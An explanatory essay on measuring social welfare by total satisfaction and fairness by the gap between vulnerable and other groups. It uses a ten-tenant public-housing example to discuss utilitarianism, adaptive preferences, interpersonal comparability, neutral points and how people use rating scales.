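# Total Satisfaction as a Measure of Social Welfare and the Gap Between Vulnerable and Other Groups as a Measure of Fairness

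## The two measures and what each one reports

Evaluators use two numbers, total satisfaction and the gap between groups, to score a policy that affects many people, such as a rule for allotting public housing. The total is the sum of everyone's satisfaction and stands for social welfare. The gap is the average satisfaction of a vulnerable group minus the average satisfaction of everyone else, and it stands for fairness. The vulnerable group is the people an evaluator identifies as especially at risk or disadvantaged, such as the poorest fifth of applicants.

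Welfare economists use totals to compare tax, climate and health policies. Their theory also underlies the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments use to estimate a spending proposal's value to the whole population and assess how its costs and benefits fall on different groups. People who monitor public health track gaps between rich and poor or between regions. People who design rules for allocating scarce goods look at both totals and gaps. *SRAP-Agent* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated public housing scheme, though it calculates the gap from group totals instead of group averages.

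### Definitions

Satisfaction, which economists usually call utility, is a number that represents how well a person fares or how fully an outcome meets their preferences. It may come from a survey answer, a rating, or a formula that uses their income and health. An allocation is one way of distributing the goods at stake, and it results in a level of satisfaction for each person.

Number the people from 1 to n, call the allocation x, and write uᵢ(x) for the satisfaction of person i under it. The allocation then comes down to a list with one entry per person:

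u(x) = (u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x))

The legal scholar Matthew Adler calls this list a well-being vector. His *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024) divides policy evaluation into two steps, first turning outcomes into such lists and then ranking the lists. The total and the gap both belong to the second step. Two allocations that produce the same list have the same total and the same gap, even if officials picked the winners by lottery in one and by favouritism in the other.

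A social welfare function is any rule that turns everyone's satisfaction into one score for society, so that a higher score means a better allocation. Economists write it W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) and often name it after Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, whose work on it the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* dates to 1938 and 1947. The letter W leaves the rule open. One possible rule, maximin, scores an allocation by the satisfaction of its worst-off person and ignores everybody else. The total is another:

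T(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

This is the utilitarian measure of social welfare. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) explains that adding up people's answers to a life-satisfaction question counts every individual equally and treats every point on the scale as equally valuable. A rise from 2 to 3 therefore adds as much as a rise from 9 to 10. British officials call the unit a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year.

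The mean is the total divided by the number of people, T(x)/n. When every allocation covers the same people, the mean and the total rank the allocations in the same order, so an evaluator can report either. The rankings can differ when the number of people changes. For example, twenty tenants who average 5 points have a higher total (100) than ten tenants who average 7 (70).

For the gap, let v be the number of people in the vulnerable group, which leaves n − v others:

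G(x) = (sum of uᵢ(x) over the vulnerable) / v − (sum of uᵢ(x) over the others) / (n − v)

A gap of zero means that the two groups have the same average. A negative gap means that the vulnerable group is worse off, and a positive gap means that it is better off. The gap keeps the unit of the underlying measure, so a gap of −5 on a rating scale means that the vulnerable group averages five rating points lower. In its handbook on monitoring inequality, the World Health Organization calls the same calculation the "difference" and usually subtracts the lower figure from the higher to get a positive result. For example, the WHO's *Pairwise summary measures of health inequality* reports that skilled health workers in Indonesia attended 95.6% of births among the most educated women and 43.0% among the least educated, a difference of 52.6 percentage points. With the least educated women as the vulnerable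 group, the gap is −52.6 percentage points.

The gap compares group averages, so it gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. The WHO handbook describes this as the usual practice. As a result, the same change in one person's satisfaction affects the gap more when that person belongs to the smaller group.

The last definition is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In symbols, a move from x to y is a Pareto improvement if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one. The test doesn't add up satisfaction or weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which made it attractive to economists such as John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, who wanted to judge policies without comparing satisfaction across people. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the test generally can't rank public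 policies, since most of them hurt some people for the benefit of others.

### Ten tenants and four allocations

Suppose ten tenants, two of them vulnerable, rate their housing from 0 to 10. A housing office can choose among four allocations.

| Allocation | Two vulnerable tenants | Eight other tenants | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 8 each | 70 | −5 |
| B | 6 and 6 | 7 each | 68 | −1 |
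| C | 3 and 3 | 4 each | 38 | −1 |
| D | 2 and 10 | 7 each | 68 | −1 |

For allocation A, the total is 3 + 3 + (8 × 8) = 70. The vulnerable tenants average 3 and the others average 8, so the gap is 3 − 8 = −5. For D, the vulnerable tenants average (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and the others average 7, so the gap is −1.

Ranked by total satisfaction, A comes first, B and D tie two points behind, and C is far below. Moving from A to B would give each of the two vulnerable tenants three points, six in all, and take one point from each of the other eight tenants, eight in all. The total would fall by two, because small losses to many people can outweigh larger gains to a few. Philosophers and economists have serious arguments for and against accepting this ranking.

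A ranks last by gap, and B, C and D tie. But B and C are very different places to live, because every tenant's score is three points lower in C than in B. The gap is the same in both because it is an absolute measure. The WHO's *Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality* states that absolute measures stay constant when the values in all groups change by the same amount. The total falls from 68 in B to 38 in C.

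Comparing A with C is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the gap alone. The gap narrows from −5 to −1, but only because the other eight tenants lose half their satisfaction. The vulnerable tenants still rate their homes at 3. Philosophers call this levelling down, and milder versions appear in real statistics. *Has well-being become more inclusive over the past decade?* (OECD, 2024), which covers a group of mostly rich countries, reports that the share of people who felt a lot of worry on the previous day rose between 2008–10 and 2022–23, from 31% to 34% among men and from 37% to 39% among women. The difference between the sexes shrank from six points to five, although both became more worried.

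The Pareto test ranks only two of the six pairings. A is better than C for eight tenants and no worse for the other two, and B is better than C for all ten. In every other pairing, some tenants are better off and others worse off. This includes C against D, because one vulnerable tenant is a point worse off in D.

The total and the gap together work better than either alone, because the total rules out C and the gap shows the low position of the vulnerable tenants in A. But they cannot distinguish B from D, which both have a total of 68 and a gap of −1, although D contains the lowest rating in the table, a 2, as well as the highest, a 10. The tenant with the 2 would be better off in any other allocation.

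A little algebra shows why. Call the average of the non-vulnerable tenants m. The vulnerable average is then m + G, and the total is

T = v(m + G) + (n − v)m = nm + vG

so that m = (T − vG)/n. For both B and D this gives (68 + 2)/10 = 7, and hence a vulnerable average of 6. Anyone who knows the size of the groups can therefore work back from the total and the gap to the two group averages, and can get no further. The pair carries the same information as those two averages. How satisfaction varies inside a group has no effect on either number, so D, which is B with four points moved from one vulnerable tenant to the other, scores exactly as B does.

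The two numbers are also not enough to choose between A and B. A's total satisfaction is two points higher, and B's gap is four points smaller, but neither measure specifies how many points of total satisfaction a one-point reduction in the gap is worth.

### The decisions an evaluator makes

Producing the table required several choices. Adler lists the parts of an evaluation that rests on a social welfare function: a population, a set of possible outcomes, a measure of well-being, a rule for ranking the resulting lists of well-being levels, and a way of handling uncertainty about which outcome a policy will bring. An evaluation that also reports a gap needs choices about groups. The main decisions follow in the order an evaluator faces them.

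1. Whose satisfaction counts. The table covers ten tenants. If the evaluator also counted the applicants who received no home, both the total and the gap could change.

2. What satisfaction is, and how to measure it. The ratings might reflect how people feel, how far they got what they wanted, or how good their housing is by some outside standard. A person can score high on one of these and low on another.

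3. How to put different people's numbers on one scale. The total makes sense only if one point means the same amount for every tenant, a condition called unit comparability. To read a gap of zero as equal satisfaction, the evaluator also needs level comparability, which means that the same score stands for the same degree of satisfaction in everyone.

4. Which social welfare function to use. Adding is one choice among many. Maximin would put B first, with a score of 6, and D last, with a score of 2, whereas the total ranks them level.

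5. Who belongs to the vulnerable group, and whom to compare them with. If the housing office moved one of the tenants who rate allocation B at 7 into the vulnerable group, the gap would shrink from −1 to about −0.67. Nobody's housing would have changed, and the total would still be 68.

6. Which outcome to compare, and by what formula. In Los Angeles, a committee of the city's homeless services authority reported in 2018 on the system that matches homeless people to housing. As *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) recounts, the system seemed to match Black and White people to housing at equal rates, yet Black people returned to homelessness at a higher rate than any other group. A gap in matching rates would have been close to zero, and a gap in lasting housing would not. The formula matters too. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*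 (2022) applied two fairness metrics to the records of a regional homeless system, and they disagreed on whether its allocation favoured households with children or those without.

7. Whether a narrower gap is good news. The OECD prints the trend for each group next to the change in the gap, so that a reader can see whether the worse-off group rose or the better-off group fell.

8. How to bring the total and the gap together. An evaluator can merge them into one score, set a limit on one and maximise the other, or hand both to whoever decides. The UK government leaves the final balance to decision makers. Where its analysts give extra weight to benefits for poorer households, they must show the unweighted figures alongside, so that the effect of the weights is visible.

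## Deciding what counts as satisfaction

Nothing in the housing table specified what the tenants were rating. An evaluator has to settle that before adding the numbers up.

### Four meanings of the number

Jeremy Bentham and many utilitarians after him took satisfaction to be a mental state such as pleasure or happiness. An evaluator who agrees needs to know how people feel, and might ask them how happy they were yesterday.

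Other economists work with preferences and count people as doing well when they get what they want, even if it doesn't make them feel any better. They often infer preferences from choices. If you take one flat when you could have had another, they assign a higher utility to the one you took.

A life-satisfaction question, such as the one the WELLBY is based on, asks people to judge their lives as a whole. Their answers may combine feelings, achievements and hopes.

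An evaluator can also score the features of what a person received, without asking that person anything. Health economists do something like this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Manski (2025) explains in *What is the general Welfare?* that they give each state of health a value, with 0 for death and 1 for perfect health, and add up the values over the years a patient can expect to live. The values are averages from surveys in which people choose between hypothetical states of health, so a patient's score depends on what other people prefer.

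Suppose Maria, one of the two vulnerable tenants, has moved from a hostel into a small, damp flat across town from her sister. She is sleeping properly for the first time in two years, and her mood averages 6 out of 10. She had wanted a ground-floor flat near her sister, and this one was close to the bottom of her list, so her preference score is 2. When someone asks about her life as a whole, she thinks of the hostel and answers 7. The housing office's formula for size, damp and location gives the flat a 3. Suppose also that the other vulnerable tenant has the same four scores and that the eight remaining tenants average 7 on every measure.

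| What the number stands for | Maria's score | Total for ten tenants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 68 | −1 |
| Fulfilled preferences | 2 | 60 | −5 |
| Life satisfaction | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| Features of the home | 3 | 62 | −4 |

An evaluator could report complete equality or a five-point gap for the same people in the same homes.

Two of these meanings can conflict even when a person's tastes stay the same. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an abstract case in *The Standard of Living* (1985) that can be applied to housing. Suppose a tenant moves from an old flat to a new one. Last year she would have rated the old flat 8 and the new one 9. This year, after a bereavement, she would rate them 5 and 6. She prefers the new flat in both years, so by her preferences she is better off, but her satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 6. A before-and-after survey would record the move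 as a loss of two points, although she is one point more satisfied than she would be in the old flat.

Choices are an imperfect guide too, because people also choose for reasons other than their own satisfaction. Sen's examples include national pride, a football team and the benefit of a great aunt. An applicant may pick a worse flat because it is near a child's school. In a 2014 study, Daniel Benjamin and three other economists asked graduating medical students how they had ranked training programmes and how happy they expected to be in each. The students usually ranked first the programme they expected to make them happiest, but prestige, location and career prospects also helped to explain their rankings.

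### What people have in mind when they answer

Asking people directly seems to avoid these problems, but only if they all understand the question the same way. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people a well-being question and then asking what they had been thinking about when they answered.

Their first survey, in 2014, had 3,040 American respondents. Each answered one of eight questions, including standard ones about happiness and life satisfaction, and then moved sliders to show how much weight they had put on different areas of life, periods of time and groups of people. Income and financial security got the most weight overall, followed by family life and physical health. Three-quarters of those who answered the happiness question said they had put some weight on other people's situation as well as their own.

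The second survey, in 2022, had 1,497 respondents, who each answered five questions. After each question they divided 100 points among periods of time and another 100 among groups of people. The table shows the average number of points they gave to the past week and to themselves.

| Question | Points on the past week | Points on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness yesterday | 88 | 82 |
| Happiness, "taking all things together" | 47 to 58 | 77 |
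| Life satisfaction | 47 to 58 | 72 |
| Personal well-being | 47 to 58 | 84 |
| Well-being of "you and your family" | 47 to 58 | 40 |

Respondents took the standard questions to be mostly about their own recent lives, but also to a fair extent about their families and the more distant past. If a mother's answer partly reflects how her children are doing, and the evaluator also adds the children's own ratings to the total, the children count more than once.

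The answers also differed between social groups, which matters more for the gap. Respondents with household incomes under $40,000 put about six points more on the past week than those with incomes of $80,000 or more. People aged 18 to 35 put ten points more on it than people over 55. An evaluator who compares poor and better-off tenants may therefore be comparing answers to slightly different questions. Clearer wording helps, since the difference between young and old was 12 points on the general happiness question but only three on the question about yesterday.

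People may be wrong about what influenced their answers. To check, Benjamin and colleagues compared the weights on 12 areas of life with the results of an earlier study, in which people had chosen between hypothetical changes to their lives. The correlation was 0.77, so the reports are probably more than guesswork. The team advises researchers to word each question to suit its purpose, and to name a period such as yesterday or the past week when asking about current well-being. A housing office that wants ratings of homes should likewise ask about the home, not life in general. Even with suitable wording, people may use the scale differently from one another.

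### Adaptive preferences

People who live with hardship for a long time may stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, calls this adaptive preference formation and illustrates it with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If someone then kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would record no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice when the available options may have shaped those wants.

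Sen makes the same point about people. Someone who is poor, overworked and ill may still be content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. The strength of a desire is no better a guide, since people without hope learn to want little. Sen argues that comparing desires gives a distorted picture of who is well off, even if researchers can measure the desires accurately.

The distortion makes a gap look smaller than it should. Suppose the two vulnerable tenants in allocation A at first rate their homes 3, but after some years expect nothing better and rate the same homes 6. The total rises from 70 to 76 and the gap shrinks from −5 to −2, although the homes have not improved.

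Satisfaction can also fall when people begin to question their deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum spoke with severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then became much more discontented and began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The programme would probably have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

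Elster raises two problems for the theory that we should satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the theory would give no guidance. It also seems wrong to treat satisfying an adapted preference as good enough, since the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would still have been better off with them.

One reply is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This deals with the fox's case in principle, but the evaluator has to guess what Maria would want if she had ever had a real choice, because a survey can't measure that.

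Another reply is that adapting isn't always a mistake. A person may deliberately learn to enjoy a simpler life, and it would be odd to treat their contentment as an error. Philosophers distinguish this deliberate self-development from adaptation that happens without the person noticing, but both can produce the same satisfaction score.

Nussbaum's answer is to rely less on preferences. Her *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) defends a list of central human capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be. The list includes many things that people have historically preferred not to grant to women. She argues that an adequate theory of justice needs claims about basic entitlements that are partly independent of what people want. However, somebody has to write the list, and applying it will sometimes mean overruling people who sincerely disagree with it.

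An evaluator can guard against the worst error without resolving this dispute, by reporting the condition of the homes next to the ratings. This shows when vulnerable tenants give bad housing good ratings.

### Expensive tastes

Some people need more than others to reach the same level of satisfaction. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes people who need champagne and caviar to feel as well off as others do with a sandwich and beer. A planner who tries to equalise satisfaction, or to raise the least satisfied person first, gives the champagne drinkers more money.

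Maximising the total often has the opposite effect. The total grows most when money goes to the people who gain the most satisfaction from it, and a person who is hard to please may gain very little from each extra pound. Spending more on a dissatisfied tenant can therefore narrow the gap but add less to the total than spending the money on someone else.

Philosophers disagree about whether people with expensive tastes are entitled to extra help from others. John Rawls holds people responsible for their own goals. Ronald Dworkin, in a 1981 essay on equality of welfare, imagined a man called Louis who sets out to acquire refined tastes and then needs more money to be as satisfied as before. Dworkin thought it unfair to make everyone else pay for this. He proposed giving people equal shares of resources and letting them pay for their own tastes.

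In 1989, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen agreed with Dworkin about Louis but not about everyone with expensive tastes. Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare, which would give Louis nothing extra because he already had his opportunity. Cohen would compensate people for expensive tastes that they couldn't help forming and can't now get rid of. Their disagreement with Dworkin is about whether a taste you never chose is bad luck, like an illness, or part of who you are.

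The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists influenced by Arneson and Cohen separate circumstances, such as social background, from characteristics, such as effort, that can justify unequal results. One of their methods compares the average outcomes of people who share the same circumstances with the average outcomes of others. The gap between vulnerable and other groups is roughly the same comparison when the evaluator defines the vulnerable group by circumstances its members didn't choose.

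Individual ratings still mix needs with tastes. Suppose one tenant rates a flat 4 because she uses a wheelchair and can't reach the kitchen cupboards, and another rates it 4 because he wanted a river view. The total and the gap treat these ratings the same. Dworkin would say that only the first tenant has a claim on others, since he counts a disability as a shortage of resources. The simplest remedy is to ask tenants the reason for a low rating.

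### Preferences about other people

So far the tenants have cared only about their own homes. But people also care about how others live, and sometimes they want others to do badly.

In the move from allocation A to allocation B, each of the eight other tenants lost a point. Suppose their homes stay the same, and they lose the point because they dislike having the two vulnerable tenants as neighbours. The total still falls from 70 to 68. If the evaluator ignored the dislike, only the vulnerable tenants' six-point gain would count, so the total would rise to 76 and the move would look like an obvious improvement.

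Rawls used cases like this against utilitarianism. As Sen reports, Rawls held that a person who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim at all to that enjoyment. Sen thinks the objection needs only the much weaker claim that pleasure in someone else's deprivation should count for less than the same amount of pleasure in food or leisure.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi would leave out hostile preferences such as malice and envy. He argued that utilitarian concern for other people rests on goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help satisfy ill will. Dworkin would exclude more. He separated personal preferences, which are about what you get yourself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. If the total includes external preferences, a person's share depends partly on how much others like or respect them. This is true even of kind preferences, because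 someone whom many people wish well gets more weight than a lonely person.

Much of economics follows a similar rule. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says it is standard to ignore altruism and jealousy so that people's shares don't depend on how benevolent or malevolent the population happens to be.

Manski himself thinks that economists have simplified too much, and that they should try to represent the preferences people actually have. He cites a review by Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who found that many people care about equality and who argue that it makes little sense to design policies as if everybody cared only about their own consumption. Manski accepts that some people want more inequality, or want to discriminate, and that a utilitarian total could include those wishes too. His proposal concentrates on preferences for prosperity and equity. It splits each person's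 utility into two parts:

utility = satisfaction with one's own situation + satisfaction with how opportunities are distributed

The average utility in the population is then the sum of the averages of the two parts.

Manski's argument is strong when the question is what people want from their government. It is weaker as a rule for dividing up scarce homes, because it gives no reason to let a neighbour's prejudice reduce someone's chance of getting one. His split does help an evaluator avoid counting fairness twice, which happens when the evaluator adds a gap measure to a total of ratings that already include tenants' dislike of inequality. The evaluator can ask tenants separately about their own home and about how the office shared out the homes, then show the results with and without the second answer.

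### Welfarism, resources and capabilities

Sen's wider objection to all of these measures is that they assume welfarism, his term for the view that satisfaction is the only thing that matters in judging how good a situation is. Utilitarianism and maximin are both kinds of welfarism because they use only satisfaction scores. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* separates his criticism of welfarism from his criticism of adding up satisfaction, and an evaluator can accept either criticism without the other.

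Sen gives the example of equal pay. A woman should get the same pay as her male colleagues because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would leave her less satisfied than they are. Likewise, if a housing office turns down an applicant because of her race and she finds an equally good home elsewhere, she still has a complaint, though satisfaction scores would not show it.

Manski finds this puzzling. He points out that utility can include anything a person cares about, including justice, so a welfarist score need not be narrow or selfish. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates utility with personal happiness. But it makes the wrongness of discrimination depend on how many people mind it, while Sen argues that discrimination is wrong even if nobody minds.

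The best-known alternative is to look at resources. Rawls compares people by their primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. This removes the problem of expensive tastes, because nobody gets more for being hard to please. It also makes contentment in poverty irrelevant. Pigou, although a utilitarian, similarly described a national minimum standard in terms of conditions, including the quantity and quality of housing.

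Sen objects that people need different amounts of resources to live equally well. In *The Standard of Living* he compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but he is more undernourished than the other because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Judged by income or food, he would wrongly count as better off. Similarly, a second-floor flat without a lift is worth much less to a tenant who uses a wheelchair.

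Sen therefore looks at what people can do and be. He calls the living conditions people achieve "functionings" and their ability to achieve them "capabilities". For housing, functionings might include keeping warm, sleeping safely and having guests without embarrassment. Adam Smith had a similar idea when he wrote about being able to appear in public without shame, which takes more expensive clothes in some societies than in others.

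A disabled man with a cheerful temperament is the case that best separates capabilities from the other approaches. A planner who wants equal satisfaction sees no reason to help him, because he is already as satisfied as everyone else. A planner who follows Rawls looks at his income and also sees no reason. Only a planner who considers what he is able to do sees a reason to help, because he can't leave his building.

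Capabilities are harder than ratings to turn into a single number. Sen notes that if one way of life is better in some valued respect and worse in none, it is better overall. But when one flat is warmer and another is safer, the evaluator needs weights, and people disagree about those. Once the weights are set, the evaluator can calculate a total and a gap from capability scores just as from ratings, but the results depend on the evaluator's judgement about what matters rather than the tenants'. Manski distrusts this because he thinks philosophers too readily decide what is good for society regardless of what its members think. Each approach protects against the other's typical mistake, so there is good reason to report a satisfaction measure and a measure of living conditions side by side.

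### What an evaluator should record

The report should name the concept the number measures and give the exact question or formula used to produce it, because "satisfaction" alone could mean any row of Maria's table.

A study should also make clear who supplied the ratings. Tenants can rate their own homes, but a caseworker may do it for them, an analyst may write a formula, or a language model may simulate a tenant. People get used to hardship, which can raise their ratings. A formula avoids this problem but reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it.

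Finally, the evaluator should record how they score people who receive nothing. Allocation B has a total of 68 and a gap of −1. Suppose five more vulnerable applicants applied and got no home. If the evaluator leaves them out, neither number changes. If each gets a 0, the total is still 68, but the vulnerable average falls to 12/7, or about 1.7, and the gap widens to about −5.3. If the evaluator asks them to rate their lives and they average 4, the total rises to 88 and the gap is about −2.4.

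A score of 0 also assumes that no home on offer is worse than having none. Some applicants turn down homes, so this isn't always true. Health economists face the same problem with the QALY, and often allow values below 0 because some people consider certain states of health worse than death.

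## Putting different people's satisfaction on one scale

In allocation B, Maria rates her flat 6 and a neighbour rates his 7. The total and the gap both count a point from Maria as equal to a point from her neighbour. But Maria may give high marks easily while her neighbour gives them grudgingly, and we can't tell from the ratings alone.

### Robbins, Arrow and Sen

Early welfare economists compared people's satisfaction with few reservations. Pigou argued that moving income from rich to poor tends to raise the total, because a poor person gets more out of an extra pound. Lionel Robbins, a British economist, objected in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. In a 1938 article he retold a story about a Brahmin who, after hearing Bentham's system explained, replied that it couldn't be right because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy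 with the Brahmin, but could think of no experiment that would prove the man wrong. He thought economists should go on treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but admit that this is an ethical assumption.

Many economists responded by no longer comparing satisfaction between people. To explain what someone buys, they need only know how that person ranks the options, and any numbers that rise in the same order will represent the ranking. Kenneth Arrow used rankings of this kind in his impossibility theorem of 1951. He proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, so must society; the social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may dictate the result.

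In 1970 Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on allowing the rule to use only people's rankings. From rankings alone, an evaluator can't tell whether one tenant is worse off than another, or whether one gains more from a move than another loses. If the evaluator can make some of these comparisons, there are workable rules, and which ones are available depends on which comparisons are possible.

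### Which comparisons a total and a gap require

The ratio of two temperatures depends on where the scale starts. If yesterday was 10°C and today is 20°C, today's reading is twice yesterday's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50 and 68. A claim such as "today's rise was twice yesterday's" holds on both scales. Sen and later theorists test claims about satisfaction in the same way, accepting a conclusion only if it holds under every renumbering of people's scales that the evaluator can't rule out.

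*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the results for engineers whose systems share out electricity or road space. The table adapts its classification to satisfaction scores and adds the gap between vulnerable and other groups.

| What the evaluator can compare between people | Renumberings the evaluator can't rule out | Measures that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person only ranks the options | A separate increasing function for each person | The Pareto test |
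| Nothing, but each person's own gains and losses have sizes | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a and b different for each person | The Pareto test, and a product of gains over a benchmark |
| Levels only | One increasing function for everyone | Maximin |
| Units only | auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone | The total, and changes in the gap |
| Units and levels | auᵢ + b, with the same a and b for everyone | The total, the gap, and mixtures of the two |

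The housing example shows why the total requires comparable units. Suppose the two vulnerable tenants are cautious raters, and one of their points represents as much satisfaction as 1.5 of anyone else's. Multiplying their ratings by 1.5 turns their 3s in allocation A into 4.5s and their 6s in B into 9s. A's total becomes 9 + 64 = 73 and B's becomes 18 + 56 = 74, so B has the higher total. If a vulnerable tenant's point equals k of another tenant's, the totals are 64 + 6k for A and 56 + 12k for B, which are equal when k is 4/3. An evaluator who prefers A because of its higher total is therefore assuming that k is less than 4/3. Reporting this threshold helps readers judge whether they accept the assumption.

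Suppose instead that a point is worth the same for everyone, but the vulnerable tenants rate everything two points too low. Adding 2 to their ratings gives A a total of 74 and B a total of 72. A is still two points ahead, because the correction adds four points to both. The gap in B, however, changes from −1 to +1, so the vulnerable tenants go from being worse off than the others to being better off.

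In general, if the evaluator multiplies everyone's satisfaction by a and adds a personal constant bᵢ, the new gap is

G′ = aG + (average bᵢ of the vulnerable) − (average bᵢ of the others)

The last two terms are the same in every allocation, so they cancel when the evaluator compares two allocations. Moving from A to B raises the gap by four points, whether from −5 to −1 or from −3 to +1. Measuring a change in the signed gap therefore requires only comparable units, but showing that a gap exists, or that a policy has closed it, also requires comparable levels.

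Saying that the gap narrowed also requires comparing the two groups' satisfaction levels, although it sounds like a claim about change. If the vulnerable tenants rate everything four points too low, the true gap is −1 in A and +3 in B. The signed gap still rises by four points from A to B, but the distance between the groups grows from one point to three.

Comparable levels without comparable units aren't enough to measure the gap either, unless everyone within each group is equally satisfied. In allocation D, the vulnerable tenants rate their homes 2 and 10 and the others all rate theirs 7, so the gap is −1. Suppose everyone uses the scale in the same way, but its steps get bigger towards the top, so that a rating r stands for r²/10. The 2 becomes 0.4, the 10 stays at 10 and the 7s become 4.9. The vulnerable average is now 5.2 and the gap is +0.3, although the tenants' order from least to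 most satisfied hasn't changed.

When the evaluator can't compare anything between people, Arrow's problem returns, even if each person's own gains have sizes. Hall and colleagues note that the evaluator can avoid this by picking a benchmark that is worse for everyone than any available option and multiplying people's gains over it. This is John Nash's bargaining solution. With a benchmark of 0, allocation A scores 3² × 8⁸ and B scores 6² × 7⁸, which is about 37% higher. Multiplying the vulnerable tenants' ratings by 1.5 raises both products by the same factor, so B stays ahead. But the answer depends on the benchmark. If every tenant would rate the benchmark at −5, five points below the bottom of the scale, A scores very slightly higher.

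Hall and colleagues apply the classification to solar panels that a grid operator has to turn down when the network is overloaded. If the operator knows that a lost unit of electricity costs each owner the same, it can minimise the total loss. If the costs differ and the operator can't check them, the Nash rule is the safer choice. If the operator can tell only who is worst affected, it should protect that owner. They recommend that designers publish their assumption about comparability with the rule, which is also good advice for a housing office.

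### Where zero lies

When every allocation covers the same people, the choice of zero doesn't affect how the totals rank, because moving it changes them all by the same amount. When the number of people varies, the choice of zero can change the ranking. Counted from 0, twenty tenants who average 5 points have a total of 100, and ten who average 7 have a total of 70. But if a home rated 4 is no better than having none, and satisfaction is counted from 4 instead, the larger group's total is 20 × 1 = 20 and the smaller group's is 10 × 3 = 30. The smaller group has the higher total whenever zero is set above 3 on the original scale.

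Ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is set. In allocation A the vulnerable tenants have 3/8, or 37.5%, of the others' satisfaction. If the office had numbered its scale from 1 to 11, the figure would be 4/9, or about 44%.

The issue is most serious when a policy affects how long people live. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, gives the example of two programmes for 100 people. The first raises their life satisfaction from 6 to 8 for a year, which is worth 200 WELLBYs. The second leaves them at 6 and gives each of them an extra year of life. Those extra years are worth 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point, the level of satisfaction that is as good as not existing, is 0, and 100 if it is 5.

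The Institute asked 128 people in the UK about this point in a pilot survey. On average, they answered 5.3 when asked at what level they would be as satisfied as dissatisfied with life, and 1.3 when asked at what level life would stop being worth living for them. Nearly half answered 0 to the second question. With a neutral point of 1.3, the life-extending programme is worth 470 WELLBYs, more than the other programme. With a neutral point of 5.3, it is worth only 70, far less than the other. The sample is too small to settle where the neutral point lies, and respondents may have reasons to go on living that they don't count as satisfaction. But the two averages are far enough apart to show that "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is a poor substitute for "no better than being dead".

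### How people use rating scales

How well real ratings meet these conditions is partly an empirical question. Random differences in how people use the scale largely cancel out in the averages of large groups, but systematic differences don't. Montgomery (2022), cited by the Happier Lives Institute, found that women use life-satisfaction scales more generously than men. If so, a woman who rates her satisfaction 7 is, on average, less satisfied than a man who does the same, and a survey in which women report equal or higher satisfaction can hide a gap.

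People's ratings can differ partly because they interpret the ends of the scale differently. In the pilot, 34% of respondents took a 10 to mean the most satisfied any human could be, while 42% took it to mean the most satisfied they personally could become. For 0, 48% thought of the least satisfied any human could be and 34% of the least satisfied they personally could become. A wheelchair user who rates her life against the best she could personally reach may give a higher number than if she compared it with the best life anyone could have. Only 70% of respondents applied the same standard at both ends, although some of the others may have answered carelessly.

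The pilot also tested whether people space the numbers evenly, and 56% said they did. Respondents then gave the heights, incomes and numbers of friends they would rate 0, 5 and 10. The average heights were nearly evenly spaced, at 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, but the average incomes were not, at about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000. Richer respondents didn't seem to set a higher bar for a 10, and neither did taller ones, which is reassuring for comparisons between groups.

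For *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, Mark Fabian, Caspar Kaiser and colleagues held long interviews in which 100 UK residents explained how they arrived at their ratings. The interviews supported earlier evidence that the ratings do measure life satisfaction, but respondents rarely said they used the scale evenly, and many didn't use the top of it. Someone who never goes above 8 can't report an improvement from there. If a policy made all ten tenants better off, the vulnerable tenants could move from 3 to 5 while their contented neighbours stayed at 8, and the gap would shrink from −5 to −3 even if the neighbours had gained just as much.

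The interviews also suggest that a major shock can change what the numbers mean to a person, which researchers call scale norming. Suppose a tenant rates his life 7, then becomes seriously ill. A year later he is less satisfied but still answers 7, because he now uses it to mean a good week for someone in his condition. People can also adapt to hardship and really become more content, and we can't tell from ratings alone which of the two has happened.

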